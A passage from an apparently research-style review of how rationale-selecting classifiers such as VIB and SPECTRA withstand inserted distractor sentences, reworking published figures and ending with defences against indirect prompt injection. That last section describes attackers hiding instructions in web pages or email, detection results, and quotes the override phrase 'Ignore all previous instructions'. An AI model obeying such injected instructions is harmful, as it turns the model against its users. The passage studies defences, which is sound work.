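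The table covers only the tailored sentences, because random words and Wikipedia sentences did little harm. Each cell gives the clean score, the attacked score and, in brackets, the gap. The last column is the accuracy of always answering with the most common label.

| Dataset | Full-context BERT | VIB | SPECTRA | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) | 50.7 |
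| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) | 54.8 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) | – |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) | 68.9 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) | 50.0 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the scores beside them because of rounding. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues give VIB's gaps on FEVER and MultiRC as 4.2 and 0.7, but the scores yield 5.2 and 1.8.)

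On attacked text, VIB beats BERT by 28.5 points on Beer, 4.7 on FEVER and only 0.6 on MultiRC, but trails it by 2.6 on SQuAD and 20 on Hotel. SPECTRA clearly beats BERT only on Beer. It is 0.3 points ahead on MultiRC and behind on the other three datasets.

On beer reviews, adding one sentence about tea or a similar object makes BERT do worse than a classifier that gives every review the same label. VIB gets 12% of the attacked reviews wrong, compared with 40.5% for BERT, and it is just as accurate on clean reviews. On the Hotel dataset the result is reversed, and SPECTRA does barely better than random guessing.

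### Why the gap gives a more favourable picture

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust than full-context ones on four of the five tasks. This holds for the gaps of VIB and SPECTRA, which are smaller than BERT's on every task except Hotel. But by attacked score, VIB beats BERT on only three tasks and SPECTRA on only two, and one of each model's wins is by less than a point.

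The two measures differ because a gap can shrink in two ways. Write $C$ for a clean score and $A$ for an attacked score, with B for BERT and R for the rationale model. Then

$$(C_B - A_B) - (C_R - A_R) = (C_B - C_R) + (A_R - A_B).$$

The left side is how much smaller the rationale model's gap is. On the right, the first term is what the rationale model gives up on clean text, and the second is what it gains on attacked text. Only the second term is a benefit. The scores above give:

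| | Gap smaller by | Lost on clean text | Gained on attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIB, FEVER | 7.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| VIB, MultiRC | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| VIB, SQuAD | 7.5 | 10.1 | −2.6 |
| VIB, Beer | 28.5 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| VIB, Hotel | −14.5 | 5.5 | −20.0 |
| SPECTRA, FEVER | 5.3 | 6.7 | −1.4 |
| SPECTRA, MultiRC | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| SPECTRA, SQuAD | 8.1 | 21.7 | −13.6 |
| SPECTRA, Beer | 28.6 | −1.6 | 30.2 |
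| SPECTRA, Hotel | −23.0 | 5.0 | −28.0 |

The gap between clean and attacked scores is most misleading for SPECTRA on SQuAD. SPECTRA's gap is 8 points smaller than BERT's, but its F1 is almost 22 points lower on clean paragraphs and almost 14 points lower on attacked ones. On MultiRC, all three models score between 63.0 and 63.6 under attack, and the rationale models have smaller gaps because they score 5 to 7 points lower than BERT on clean input.

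The losses on clean SQuAD paragraphs probably occur because the selector sometimes drops the sentence that contains the answer, and the predictor then can't be right. A version of VIB that also learned from the marked answer sentences kept just as much text, 70%, and came within a point of BERT on clean paragraphs. Keeping 70% of a paragraph is therefore enough if that text includes the answer sentence.

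Whether a rationale model is worth having also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose it loses $c$ points on clean inputs and gains $g$ on attacked ones. It has the better average score once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

On FEVER, VIB is the better choice only if more than $2.9/7.6$, or 38%, of inputs are attacked. On MultiRC the threshold is 90%. Few systems face attacks on that scale, although attacked inputs might reasonably count for more than ordinary ones in a high-stakes system. On Beer, VIB performs no worse on clean reviews, so it is the better choice if any reviews are attacked.

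Researchers have therefore summarized the same results in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues write that rationale models "show promise", while Zhang, Kong and colleagues, who later attacked the rationales themselves, cite that paper for showing how vulnerable these models' predictions are.

### Where the gain on FEVER comes from

If selection works as a filter, VIB should do well when it leaves out the attack sentence and no better than BERT when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues' breakdown of FEVER inputs by what VIB had kept makes it possible to check this. Averaging over the inputs with and without the marked evidence gives:

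| | Share of inputs | VIB's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack sentence left out | 44% | 87.4 |
| Attack sentence kept | 56% | 79.5 |

The first figure is almost the same as VIB's clean score of 87.8, and the second is close to BERT's score of 77.9 under attack. So VIB's whole advantage seems to come from the inputs where it filtered out the attack. When the attack sentence gets through, the predictor seems about as easy to mislead as an ordinary classifier. The two groups of inputs may not be equally hard, but the figures fit this explanation well.

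Without any training on attacks, the selector let through more than half of the attack sentences, which suggests that it had a lot of room for improvement. Chen and colleagues then trained it to leave out random Wikipedia sentences, with considerable success.

### A dirty car in a hotel review

VIB does far better than BERT on Beer and far worse on Hotel, although the two attacks have the same form. Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the adjectives. They inserted sentences of the form "My car is dirty" into hotel reviews and "The tea is horrible" into beer reviews, and counted how often VIB's selector picked the adjective:

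| Dataset | Adjectives | Picked by VIB |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | dirty, clean | 98.5% |
| Hotel | old, new | 50% |
| Beer | horrible, fabulous | 20.5% |

The hotel task is to judge cleanliness, so "dirty" and "clean" are the most useful words in the training data. In ordinary reviews they nearly always describe the hotel, so the selector can do well in training without tracking what an adjective refers to. As a result, it does not learn to distinguish a dirty car from a dirty room. The attack exploits this shortcut, much as AddSent exploits the resemblance between claims and their evidence.

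The usual measures of a rationale do not reveal this failure. VIB's attack capture rate on Hotel is only 18.4%, about what we would expect if it nearly always selected just the adjective from the five tokens in "My car is dirty." Its gold rationale F1 fell only from 23.5 to 22.6, while its accuracy fell by almost 35 points.

The predictor is vulnerable on both datasets, but on Beer the selector usually keeps the adjective away from it, which explains part of the difference between the two. This follows from a rough calculation that assumes VIB makes new mistakes only when the adjective gets through. On Beer, 20.5% of the adjectives get through and VIB loses 5.8 points, so about 28% of those that get through change the answer. On Hotel, the figure is at least 35%, and higher if the other adjectives in the test got through less often than "dirty" and "clean".

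This doesn't explain why VIB does worse than BERT on Hotel. BERT always receives the adjective, yet it loses only 20 points. VIB probably does worse because it keeps just 15% of a hotel review. BERT can weigh "dirty" against everything the guest wrote about the room, while VIB's predictor sees only a few other words. If so, selection increases the effect of the words it keeps. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, VIB should do better on Hotel when it keeps more of the text, at least up to a point.

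Word choice affects the result on Beer as well. The word "horrible" in the main test isn't specific to appearance, the aspect that the model has to judge. When Chen and colleagues tried a sentence closer to the task, "The carpet looks really ugly" or "beautiful", VIB's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 83.1, nearly twice the loss in the main test. BERT's fell to 61.6, which left VIB more than 21 points ahead. Chen and colleagues don't report an equally thorough search for the adjectives that would hurt VIB most, and an attacker who knew about the selector would presumably look for them.

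### The position of the attack sentence

The scores in the main table are averages over two attack positions, and VIB's scores on SQuAD differ greatly between the two. Its F1 falls from 77.1 to 40.9 when the attack sentence is at the start of the paragraph, but only to 72.1 when the same kind of sentence is at the end. An attacker who can choose the position will put the sentence first, so the relevant score against that attacker is 40.9 rather than the average of 56.5.

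The selector is at least partly responsible. On FEVER and MultiRC, the attack capture rate falls steadily as the attack sentence moves towards the end of the document. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models have learned a bias from the training data, as full-context classifiers are known to do. Evidence in these datasets may often come early. For example, the first sentence of a Wikipedia article usually says what its subject is, which is enough to settle many claims. If so, a selector can do well by scoring early sentences higher whatever they contain.

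This bias towards early sentences does more harm on SQuAD because the selector drops only about two sentences in six. Even a mild bias is then enough to make it keep an attack sentence at the start, and the same bias makes it more likely to drop one at the end. Part of VIB's good result for the end position may therefore come from the sentence's position rather than from recognising the attack.

The position of the attack sentence seems to affect accuracy less on FEVER than on SQuAD. In the breakdown above, VIB scored 83.0 on FEVER with the attack sentence at the start. Its average over both positions was 82.6, though the two figures may come from different sets of examples. Position may matter less partly because the FEVER attack, unlike the SQuAD one, doesn't supply a ready-made wrong answer.

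### A selector with little reason to remove text

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on SQuAD with their own rationale model. Their main interest was in training the selector on attacks, but they also trained one version on clean paragraphs alone. Its F1 scores, next to those of an ordinary BERT model, were:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | BERT rationale model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean paragraphs | 86.4 | 86.6 |
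| AddSent, raw sentences | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| AddSent, rewritten by people | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| AddOneSent, rewritten by people | 71.2 | 70.4 |

The rationale model is 0.8 to 1 point worse on all three attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small may well be chance. Adding a selector probably made no difference, even though it doubled the model's size.

This selector fails in a different way from VIB's, which loses 10 points on clean paragraphs. Without labels for individual tokens, the training loss for Zhang and colleagues' model reduces to

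$$\ell = -\log q(y \mid \hat r \odot x) + \lambda_2 \lVert \hat r \rVert,$$

where $\hat r$ is the soft mask and $\lambda_2$ sets the penalty for keeping text. They tried values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and chose among them by the score on clean development data. Nothing in this procedure requires the selector to drop a fixed share of the text, as VIB's must. Dropping text from a clean SQuAD paragraph brings little benefit and risks losing the answer, so the procedure favours a selector that keeps nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how much this one kept, but a clean score equal to BERT's suggests that it removed very little. A filter like that behaves like an ordinary classifier, under attack as well as on clean text.

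Jia and Liang put their sentences at the end of the paragraph, so the AddOneSent row allows a rough comparison with Chen and colleagues' results for that position. VIB scored 72.1 there, Zhang and colleagues' rationale model 70.4 and their ordinary BERT 71.2. The training set-ups differ, but such similar scores suggest that VIB lost only 5 points more because its clean score was low than because it was protected from the attack. If Chen and colleagues' BERT also scored about 71 with the attack sentence at the end, its average of 59.1 over the two positions implies a score of about 47 with the sentence at the start, which is better than VIB's 40.9.

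### A partial replication with RoBERTa

The closest study to a replication is *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024), which uses RoBERTa-base on FEVER and MultiRC and puts an AddSent-style sentence before the document. For the claim "Earl Scruggs was a musician who played banjo", the attack sentence is "manchester archer was a songwriter who played mandolin".

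Their version of VIB isn't quite the one that Chen and colleagues tested, because it also learned from human-marked evidence for a quarter of the training examples. They give each loss as a percentage of the clean F1 score instead of in points. Multiplying out gives approximate attacked scores:

| Dataset | Model | Clean F1 | Relative loss | Attacked F1 (approx.) | Attack capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
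| FEVER | Full context | 91.8 | 11.2% | 82 | – |
| FEVER | VIB | 85.1 | 12.0% | 75 | 100% |
| MultiRC | Full context | 72.0 | 29.6% | 51 | – |
| MultiRC | VIB | 67.5 | 4.9% | 64 | 93% |

Yeo and colleagues say that their findings agree with those of Chen and colleagues, but the agreement is hard to see on FEVER. It was the only sentence-level task on which VIB clearly helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, VIB's selector let through every attack sentence, and the model lost slightly more than the full-context classifier in relative terms and about 7 points in attacked score.

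The MultiRC result looks much better for VIB, but filtering can't explain it, because 93% of the attack sentences get through. Perhaps VIB's predictor had learned to rely less on sentences that resemble the question, or the full-context model was unusually fragile. The full-context model lost nearly 30% of its F1, whereas Chen and colleagues' BERT lost about 11% of its accuracy. Their VIB also let through far fewer attack sentences on MultiRC, an average of 35.8% over both positions.

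Yeo and colleagues may have used a weak implementation of VIB. On clean FEVER documents, the model's rationales matched the human evidence with an F1 of 38.4, while Paranjape and colleagues had reported 63.9 for the same method. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that VIB never works on FEVER, but it shows that Chen and colleagues' result depends on details of training and architecture, including whether the selector and predictor share one encoder, as they do here.

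Yeo and colleagues' own method did better without training on attacks. It uses a separate model for natural language inference, which judges whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The selector learns to keep sentences that support a true claim or contradict a false one. The sentence about the songwriter does neither, since it concerns someone else, so this training should teach the selector to reject it. On FEVER, the selector kept 32.3% of the attack sentences, and the attacked F1 was about 85, higher than that of the full-context model. On MultiRC, it still kept 67.2%. The method does need some human-marked evidence, as Yeo and colleagues tuned the inference model on 10% of it.

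### The same trade-off in large language models

Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in much larger models, without a trained selector. In *EXCISE*, they added one distracting sentence to descriptions of medical cases, each followed by a multiple-choice question. One such sentence, "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers", made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer "teardrop cells" instead of "smudge cells". Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points.

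One of the defences tested is close to a rationale model in form. The language model first rewrites the case without the irrelevant parts, then answers from the rewritten version. This raised accuracy on attacked questions by 2.8, 8.1 and 15.0 points for three models, and lowered it by at most 0.6 points on clean MedQA questions, the medical exam questions that the attacks modify. When the rewritten case still contained the distracting sentence, the gain was at most 0.9 points. As with VIB on FEVER, almost all of the benefit comes from the inputs where the filter works.

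Hong and colleagues also tested a filter that measures how much each sentence contributes to the model's answer and always blocks the most influential one, even when there is no attack. Accuracy rose by 7.6 to 13.5 points on attacked questions but fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points on clean ones, where the most influential sentence is often a key clinical finding. By the formula above, the filter raises overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the questions contain an attack, and for one of the three models the threshold is 56%.

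Hong and colleagues sharply reduced the loss on clean questions by blocking the sentence only if it also fitted badly with the rest of the case, judging by the model's internal vectors. This version gained 16.7 to 22.8 points on attacked questions and lost 1.5 to 2.1 on clean ones, which lowers the threshold to between 7% and 11%. The attack had some influence on the method, because they chose its settings on development questions. The parrot sentence is also easier to spot than an AddSent sentence would be, since AddSent makes its sentences resemble the question as closely as possible. The check was least reliable for remarks about other people's medical details, possibly because a relative's medical history resembles the case more closely.

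## Training the selector to leave out inserted text

VIB's selector left out the attack sentence on fewer than half of the FEVER inputs, and almost all of VIB's advantage came from those inputs. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on this by training the selector on examples of text it should drop, which they took from the attack itself. Chen and colleagues did the same with random sentences from Wikipedia.

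### Attack-token supervision

Zhang and colleagues add one attacked copy of every example to the training set. A program writes the AddSent sentence and chooses where to put it, so it can record which tokens are new. Each token gets a label $r_t$, which is 1 if the token belongs to the original text and 0 if the attack added it, so all the labels in a clean copy are 1. In the attacked Bayern document, every token of "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" is labelled 0 and the rest are labelled 1.

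The selector and predictor then minimise a joint loss:

$$\ell = \text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(\hat r, r) + \lambda_2 \lVert \hat r \rVert.$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The first term is the error in the predicted label $\hat y$, the second is the error in the soft mask $\hat r$, and the third is the size of the mask. The first two terms have equal weight ($\lambda_1 = 1$). As in the version trained only on clean paragraphs, $\lambda_2$ is at most 0.3.

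The mask error gives the selector a separate signal for every token. Suppose a token has a score of 2, which the sigmoid turns into a mask value of 0.88. If the token is genuine, its error is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$. If the attack inserted it, the error is $-\ln 0.12 \approx 2.1$. The derivative with respect to the score is $\hat r_t - r_t$, or −0.12 for the genuine token and 0.88 for the inserted one. Training therefore lowers the inserted token's score a lot and raises the genuine one's slightly. This signal has no sampling noise, and it identifies the inserted token directly rather than through the predictor's mistakes.

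At these weights, the size penalty makes little difference. Take a token that is genuine with probability $q$, as far as anyone could tell from the text. Leaving the predictor aside, and taking the size to be the sum of the mask values, the token's expected cost is

$$-q\log \hat r_t - (1-q)\log(1-\hat r_t) + \lambda_2 \hat r_t.$$

The best mask value is exactly one half when $q$, the chance that a token is genuine, equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{4}$. If the model drops tokens with mask values below one half, then even $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ only raises the value of $q$ below which a token is dropped from 50% to 57.5%. The loss thus trains the selector to remove suspicious text and hardly at all to keep the rationale short.

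Inserted tokens are also rare. MultiRC documents average 336 tokens, so if an attack sentence has ten tokens and half of the training examples contain one, only about 1.5% of all tokens are labelled 0. A selector that kept everything would get 98.5% of the labels right, so the attack capture rate is a much better test of the selector than its label accuracy.

### Attacked scores and remaining gaps

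The table compares these rationale models with ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained without attacks. Each score cell gives the clean score, the attacked score and the gap between them. The SQuAD attack sentences are the ones that people rewrote.

| | Ordinary classifier | Attack-token supervision | Rise in attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 68.6 → 62.6 (6.0) | 69.6 → 66.2 (3.4) | 3.6 |
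| BERT, FEVER | 88.2 → 78.9 (9.3) | 87.1 → 87.7 (−0.6) | 8.8 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 86.4 → 62.8 (23.6) | 86.5 → 83.1 (3.4) | 20.3 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 82.6 → 76.5 (6.1) | 85.2 → 85.1 (0.1) | 8.6 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.5 → 83.0 (10.5) | 93.4 → 93.4 (0.0) | 10.4 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 93.2 → 81.0 (12.2) | 93.3 → 91.4 (1.9) | 10.4 |
| Mean | 11.3 (gap) | 1.4 (gap) | 10.4 |

The attacked score rises in all six cases. The gap between clean and attacked scores nearly disappears in three of them, but BERT still loses 3.4 points on both MultiRC and SQuAD, and RoBERTa loses 1.9 on SQuAD.

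With this training, the mean clean score is 0.4 points higher than that of the ordinary classifiers, so the smaller gaps don't come from lower clean scores, as VIB's partly did. Clean scores fall only on FEVER, by 1.1 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa. By the break-even formula from the previous section, the BERT rationale model is the better choice on FEVER once 11% of inputs contain an attack, compared with 38% for VIB. For RoBERTa on FEVER the threshold is 1%, and in the other four cases the rationale model is better even without attacks.

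RoBERTa's clean score on MultiRC rises by 2.6 points. This may be chance, since Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, but Lee and colleagues found a similar result with a much newer reasoning model. They trained it mainly on inputs with distractors, and its performance also improved on the clean versions of their eleven benchmarks. They suggest that learning to ignore distractors makes a model better at interpreting the original text, although their training data also contained some clean examples.

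A control experiment on SQuAD shows that the gain comes from the training and not from having a selector. Zhang and colleagues trained the same BERT rationale model with and without attacks:

| Test set | Rationale model, clean training | Rationale model, attack-token supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean paragraphs | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| AddSent, raw sentences | 47.7 | 88.3 |
| AddSent, rewritten by people | 62.0 | 83.1 |
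| AddOneSent, rewritten by people | 70.4 | 84.1 |

This training gives the selector labels for the inserted tokens, but it also trains the predictor on attacked inputs. Training on such inputs makes ordinary classifiers more robust too, so the labels account for only part of the gain.

The score of 88.3 on raw sentences is higher than the clean score, so the selector probably still keeps some of the fake answer, which hints at the right one.

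### How much of the attack gets through

In the abstract of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write that rationale models can ignore over 90% of attack tokens. Their detailed figures give a more mixed picture:

| | Inserted tokens let through | Genuine tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 1.4% | 98.4% |
| BERT, FEVER | 0.2% | 96.7% |
| BERT, SQuAD | 27.8% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 6.0% | 96.7% |
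| RoBERTa, FEVER | 0.9% | 95.8% |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 16.1% | 99.0% |

The claim is true for MultiRC and FEVER, and on average, with the selectors letting through 8.7% of the inserted tokens. It is false for SQuAD, where they let through 28% and 16%.

SQuAD is also the only dataset where the test sentences differ in style from the training sentences. On MultiRC and FEVER, the same rules generated both. On SQuAD, the selector trained on the raw output of the rules but was tested on sentences that people had cleaned up. A selector can learn to use anything that separates inserted text from genuine text in training, and clumsy grammar may well be one of the easiest signs to detect. If so, the MultiRC and FEVER figures overstate how well the selector would work against an attacker who writes well. SQuAD differs in other ways too, such as its short paragraphs and fake answers. A capture rate for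 the raw SQuAD sentences would help to separate the effect of style from these other differences, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

The leaks are large enough to explain the remaining gaps, assuming that the capture rate is the share of inputs in which the whole inserted sentence gets through, and that the sentence then does as much harm as it does to an ordinary classifier. Under these assumptions, BERT should lose $0.278 \times 23.6 = 6.6$ points on SQuAD, and RoBERTa should lose $0.161 \times 12.2 = 2.0$. The actual losses are 3.4 and 1.9. BERT may lose less than expected because its selector often lets through only harmless fragments, or because the predictor has also learned to resist the attack.

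The same calculation fails for BERT on MultiRC. With a capture rate of 1.4%, the loss should be about 0.1 points, but it is 3.4. The selector isn't discarding the evidence either, since it keeps 98.6% of what human annotators marked. Removing the inserted sentence leaves a gap in the text, which could be part of the problem. The model gets 30% of clean questions wrong and is probably unsure about many others, so a small disturbance might change quite a few answers. This is only a guess, and the result could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run.

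In one example from MultiRC, a passage says that Einstein and his wife separated, and that he moved to Berlin while she stayed in Zurich with their sons. The model has to judge whether "Tete" is the right answer to the question of who didn't stay in Zurich. The attack adds "Tete didn't stay in Basel after Charles and Houben separated", the selector removes it, and the model correctly answers "false".

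In the other example, the model must judge whether "the Picts" is the correct answer to a question about the probable ancestors of the Gododdin. The passage names a different tribe. The selector removes the whole attack sentence, which is about the Mercians and the Manaw, but the model still wrongly answers "true". Zhang and colleagues suspect that a genuine sentence about the Picts misled the model. Attack-token supervision trains the selector to keep such sentences because they are part of the original text.

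### A filter, hardly an explanation

Rationales that keep this much text do little to show a person what a prediction rested on. On MultiRC, BERT's selector keeps about 331 of 336 genuine tokens, while the evidence that people marked averages 52 tokens. Using these averages, its gold rationale F1 is roughly

$$\frac{2 \times 0.986 \times 52}{331 + 52} \approx 0.27,$$

even though almost all the evidence is in the rationale. What a person could learn from the mask is which sentence the model treated as foreign. That could be useful in its own right, for example to warn someone that a document may have been tampered with.

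Even if the mask served only as a warning, users would need to interpret it with some care. On FEVER, the two selectors drop between 3.3% and 4.2% of the genuine text, or 11 to 14 tokens per document, which is about the length of a typical attack sentence. So when a document contains an attack, perhaps half of what the selector removes is genuine.

Still, this defence loses little performance on clean inputs mainly because it keeps so much text. VIB has to discard 60% of the sentences on FEVER and 80% on MultiRC, whether or not the input has been attacked. A selector trained with attack-token supervision can keep the whole document when it detects nothing suspicious.

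The drawback is that training the selector requires knowing the attack in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue that this adds little to the usual requirements of training on attacked examples, because anyone who can generate those examples also knows where the inserted text is. But they trained and tested only on AddSent, and they say that performance against unknown attacks remains to be seen.

### Augmented rationale training

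Chen and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the attack. In augmented rationale training (ART), they take two random sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of text from Wikipedia, and insert them at random places in each training passage. These sentences are decoys. An extra loss term trains the selector not to choose them. Chen and colleagues describe the term in words, but for a decoy with selection probability $p_i$ it amounts to a penalty such as

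$$-\log(1 - p_i),$$

which is 0.92 when $p_i = 0.6$ and 0.11 when $p_i = 0.1$. They stopped at two decoys per passage because BERT can take only a limited number of tokens.

The test sentences still come from the AddSent method, so the selector has never trained on anything like them. These are VIB's scores with and without ART:

| | VIB | VIB with ART | Rise in attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
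| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 87.6 → 87.0 (0.6) | 4.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 65.8 → 65.5 (0.3) | 1.9 |

(The two misprinted gaps for plain VIB are in the paper's version of this table, where they make the improvement look smaller than it is.)

For anyone already using VIB, ART is an improvement with almost no downside, because scores on clean text barely change. Even with ART, VIB scores lower than full-context BERT on clean text, so it is the better choice only when attacks are common enough. ART lowers that threshold from 38% to 25% of inputs on FEVER, and from 90% to 66% on MultiRC, which is still very high.

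ART also makes the attack capture rate depend less on where the attack sentence is. The decoys can appear anywhere in the passage, so some come early, and training penalizes a selector that favors early sentences.

### Where ART's gain comes from

Chen and colleagues repeated their breakdown of the attacked FEVER inputs after ART. Combining the new shares with plain VIB's accuracy in each case lets us check whether ART works by changing the selection.

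| In the rationale | VIB's accuracy | Share without ART | Share with ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked evidence, no attack sentence | 91.1 | 31.8% | 65.4% |
| Marked evidence and attack sentence | 83.3 | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| Neither | 77.7 | 12.0% | 25.4% |
| Attack sentence, no marked evidence | 73.6 | 22.0% | 3.2% |

(The text of the paper describes the rise from 31.8% to 65.4% as a rise in cases where the selector keeps both, but the table in the paper shows that it belongs to the first row.)

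The overall accuracy is the average of the four accuracies, weighted by the shares. The shares without ART add up to 100.1% because of rounding, so the weighted sum has to be divided by 1.001:

$$\frac{0.318 \times 91.1 + 0.343 \times 83.3 + 0.120 \times 77.7 + 0.220 \times 73.6}{1.001} \approx 83.0.$$

This matches the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured with the attack at the start of the passage. Now keep the four accuracies and put in the shares with ART:

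$$0.654 \times 91.1 + 0.060 \times 83.3 + 0.254 \times 77.7 + 0.032 \times 73.6 \approx 86.7.$$

The reported score with ART is 87.0, so better selection seems to explain nearly the whole gain, without any improvement in the predictor. The match could be partly a coincidence, because the four accuracies are for attacks at the start, while 87.0 is an average over the start and the end. The calculation also assumes that inputs that ART moves to a new row behave like the others in that row.

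The attack sentence now gets through in 9.2% of the inputs, down from 56.3%. There isn't much left to gain from lowering this further. If the selector dropped every attack sentence and found the evidence as often as it does now, in 71.4% of the inputs, the same method of calculation gives

$$0.714 \times 91.1 + 0.286 \times 77.7 \approx 87.3,$$

which is only 0.6 points more and about equal to the clean score of 87.6. If it also found the evidence every time, accuracy would be 91.1. So once ART has dealt with most of the attack sentences, the main weakness is that VIB overlooks evidence, which it does on clean text as well.

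ART only slightly increases the share of inputs where the rationale contains the evidence, from 66.1% to 71.4%, while the share with neither the evidence nor the attack more than doubles. VIB has to keep 40% of the sentences, so when it leaves out the attack sentence it has to select another, which is often just as useless, though less harmful.

### Why do random decoys help?

Surprisingly, a selector trained to reject decoys about arbitrary topics also learns to reject sentences tailored to the claim. Chen and colleagues remark on this but don't explain it. The selector may be learning to check whether a sentence fits the rest of the document. "Jason Bourne was unmarried" resembles the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, but in an article about Jennifer Lopez it is nearly as out of place as a sentence about Sonic the Hedgehog. If so, ART should work less well against attack sentences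 about the document's subject, which Chen and colleagues didn't test separately.

They suggest that more elaborate decoys, or some knowledge of the attack, might do better still. Work on mathematics problems gives some support for stronger distractors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated word problems with a controlled number of irrelevant statements. For example, a problem about the supermarkets on one campus might also give the number of supermarkets on another. Language models trained with many such statements coped better than those trained with few, including on problems unlike the ones in training. The setting has no selector, and Yang and colleagues mainly varied the amount of irrelevant material, so their result is a better argument for adding decoys than for making them more similar. Because BERT's input length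 is limited, adding decoys would require shorter passages.

Knowing the attack during training seems to add little to attacked scores on these two datasets. Under attack, BERT with attack-token supervision scores 87.7 on FEVER and 66.2 on MultiRC, and VIB with ART scores 87.0 and 65.5. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues inserted the attack at random positions and trained on only a quarter of the FEVER examples, and their ordinary BERT was already about 2 points weaker on both datasets. The difference is clearer on clean text. Compared with the full-context BERT from the same study, VIB with ART scores 3.1 points lower on FEVER and 4.9 lower on MultiRC, while BERT with attack-token supervision scores 1.1 lower on FEVER and 1.0 higher on MultiRC.

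That difference may come more from how much text each selector keeps than from the kind of examples it trained on. Nobody seems to have trained a selector like Zhang and colleagues', which can keep all of the text, on random decoys instead of AddSent sentences. Such a model might lose little performance on clean text without needing to know the attack in advance.

### The same idea against injected instructions

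Since 2025, researchers have used token labels in much the same way against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, hoping that a language model will read and obey it. The defence finds the inserted tokens and deletes them before the model starts its task. These studies tested more kinds of attack than Zhang and colleagues did, so they give a better idea of how well such training works against new ones.

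Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, inserted instructions into 100,000 texts and recorded where each one was placed. Their detector lets the language model begin a response and measures the attention from the first 32 tokens of that response to each input token. A small network then uses these measurements, rather than the token's wording, to label each input token as injected or genuine. On five open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, between 61% and 86% of the attacks succeeded without the defence, and at most 0.2% with it.

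Those test attacks were of the same types as the training attacks. On five combinations of new datasets, attack success rates stayed below 5% in 20 of 25 cases but reached 24% for one Llama model. The detector also tended to miss part of the inserted text, as the selectors did on SQuAD. Some injections contained an instruction and material for it to work on, and the detector left pieces of that material in. When the original task was to correct grammar, a judge preferred the response to the cleaned text over the response to the original text only 2% to 17% of the time, where 50% would mean no damage. Zhong and colleagues point out that a single wrong token can spoil this task. Two attacks that use the model's gradients to search for effective strings had success rates of 7% or less, even though the detector had not been trained on them.

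A more direct test of what the labels should mark comes from Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*. Their tagger is a version of RoBERTa with 279 million parameters, so it is similar in size to the selectors above. They trained one version on inserted attacks, labelling all the attack's tokens. Another version trained on 4,000 texts without any attacks, with labels on every instruction addressed to an AI system. The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded:

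| Benchmark and model | No defence | Labels on attack tokens | Labels on instructions, no attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.7% | 21.9% | 5.8% |
| BIPIA, GPT-4o | 57.1% | 56.5% | 13.8% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4 | 46.4% | 14.2% | 29.1% |

The version with attack labels had almost no effect on BIPIA, where the instructions are subtle. It beat the other version only on InjecAgent, whose attacks begin with stock phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions". We would expect this if it had learned the style of its training attacks. The two versions also trained on different texts, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

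Das and colleagues made a closer comparison by labelling the same collection of attacks in both ways and training a tagger on each version. On text from AgentDojo, the F1 for finding instructions was 0.65 for the tagger trained with whole attacks labelled and 0.95 for the one trained with only the instructions labelled. On two other test sets, the difference was at most 0.03. The second tagger has some advantage on this measure because it was trained to find instructions.

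It is harder to find a label for AddSent that doesn't depend on the attack. An instruction to an AI system is recognisable wherever it appears, but AddSent inserts ordinary statements such as "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998", which a tagger that looks for instructions would presumably leave in. According to *PARSE* (2026), some injection attacks can also imitate the language of a professional document so closely that they contain no recognisable command. Token taggers have apparently not been tested on these attacks.

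## Comparison with adversarial data augmentation

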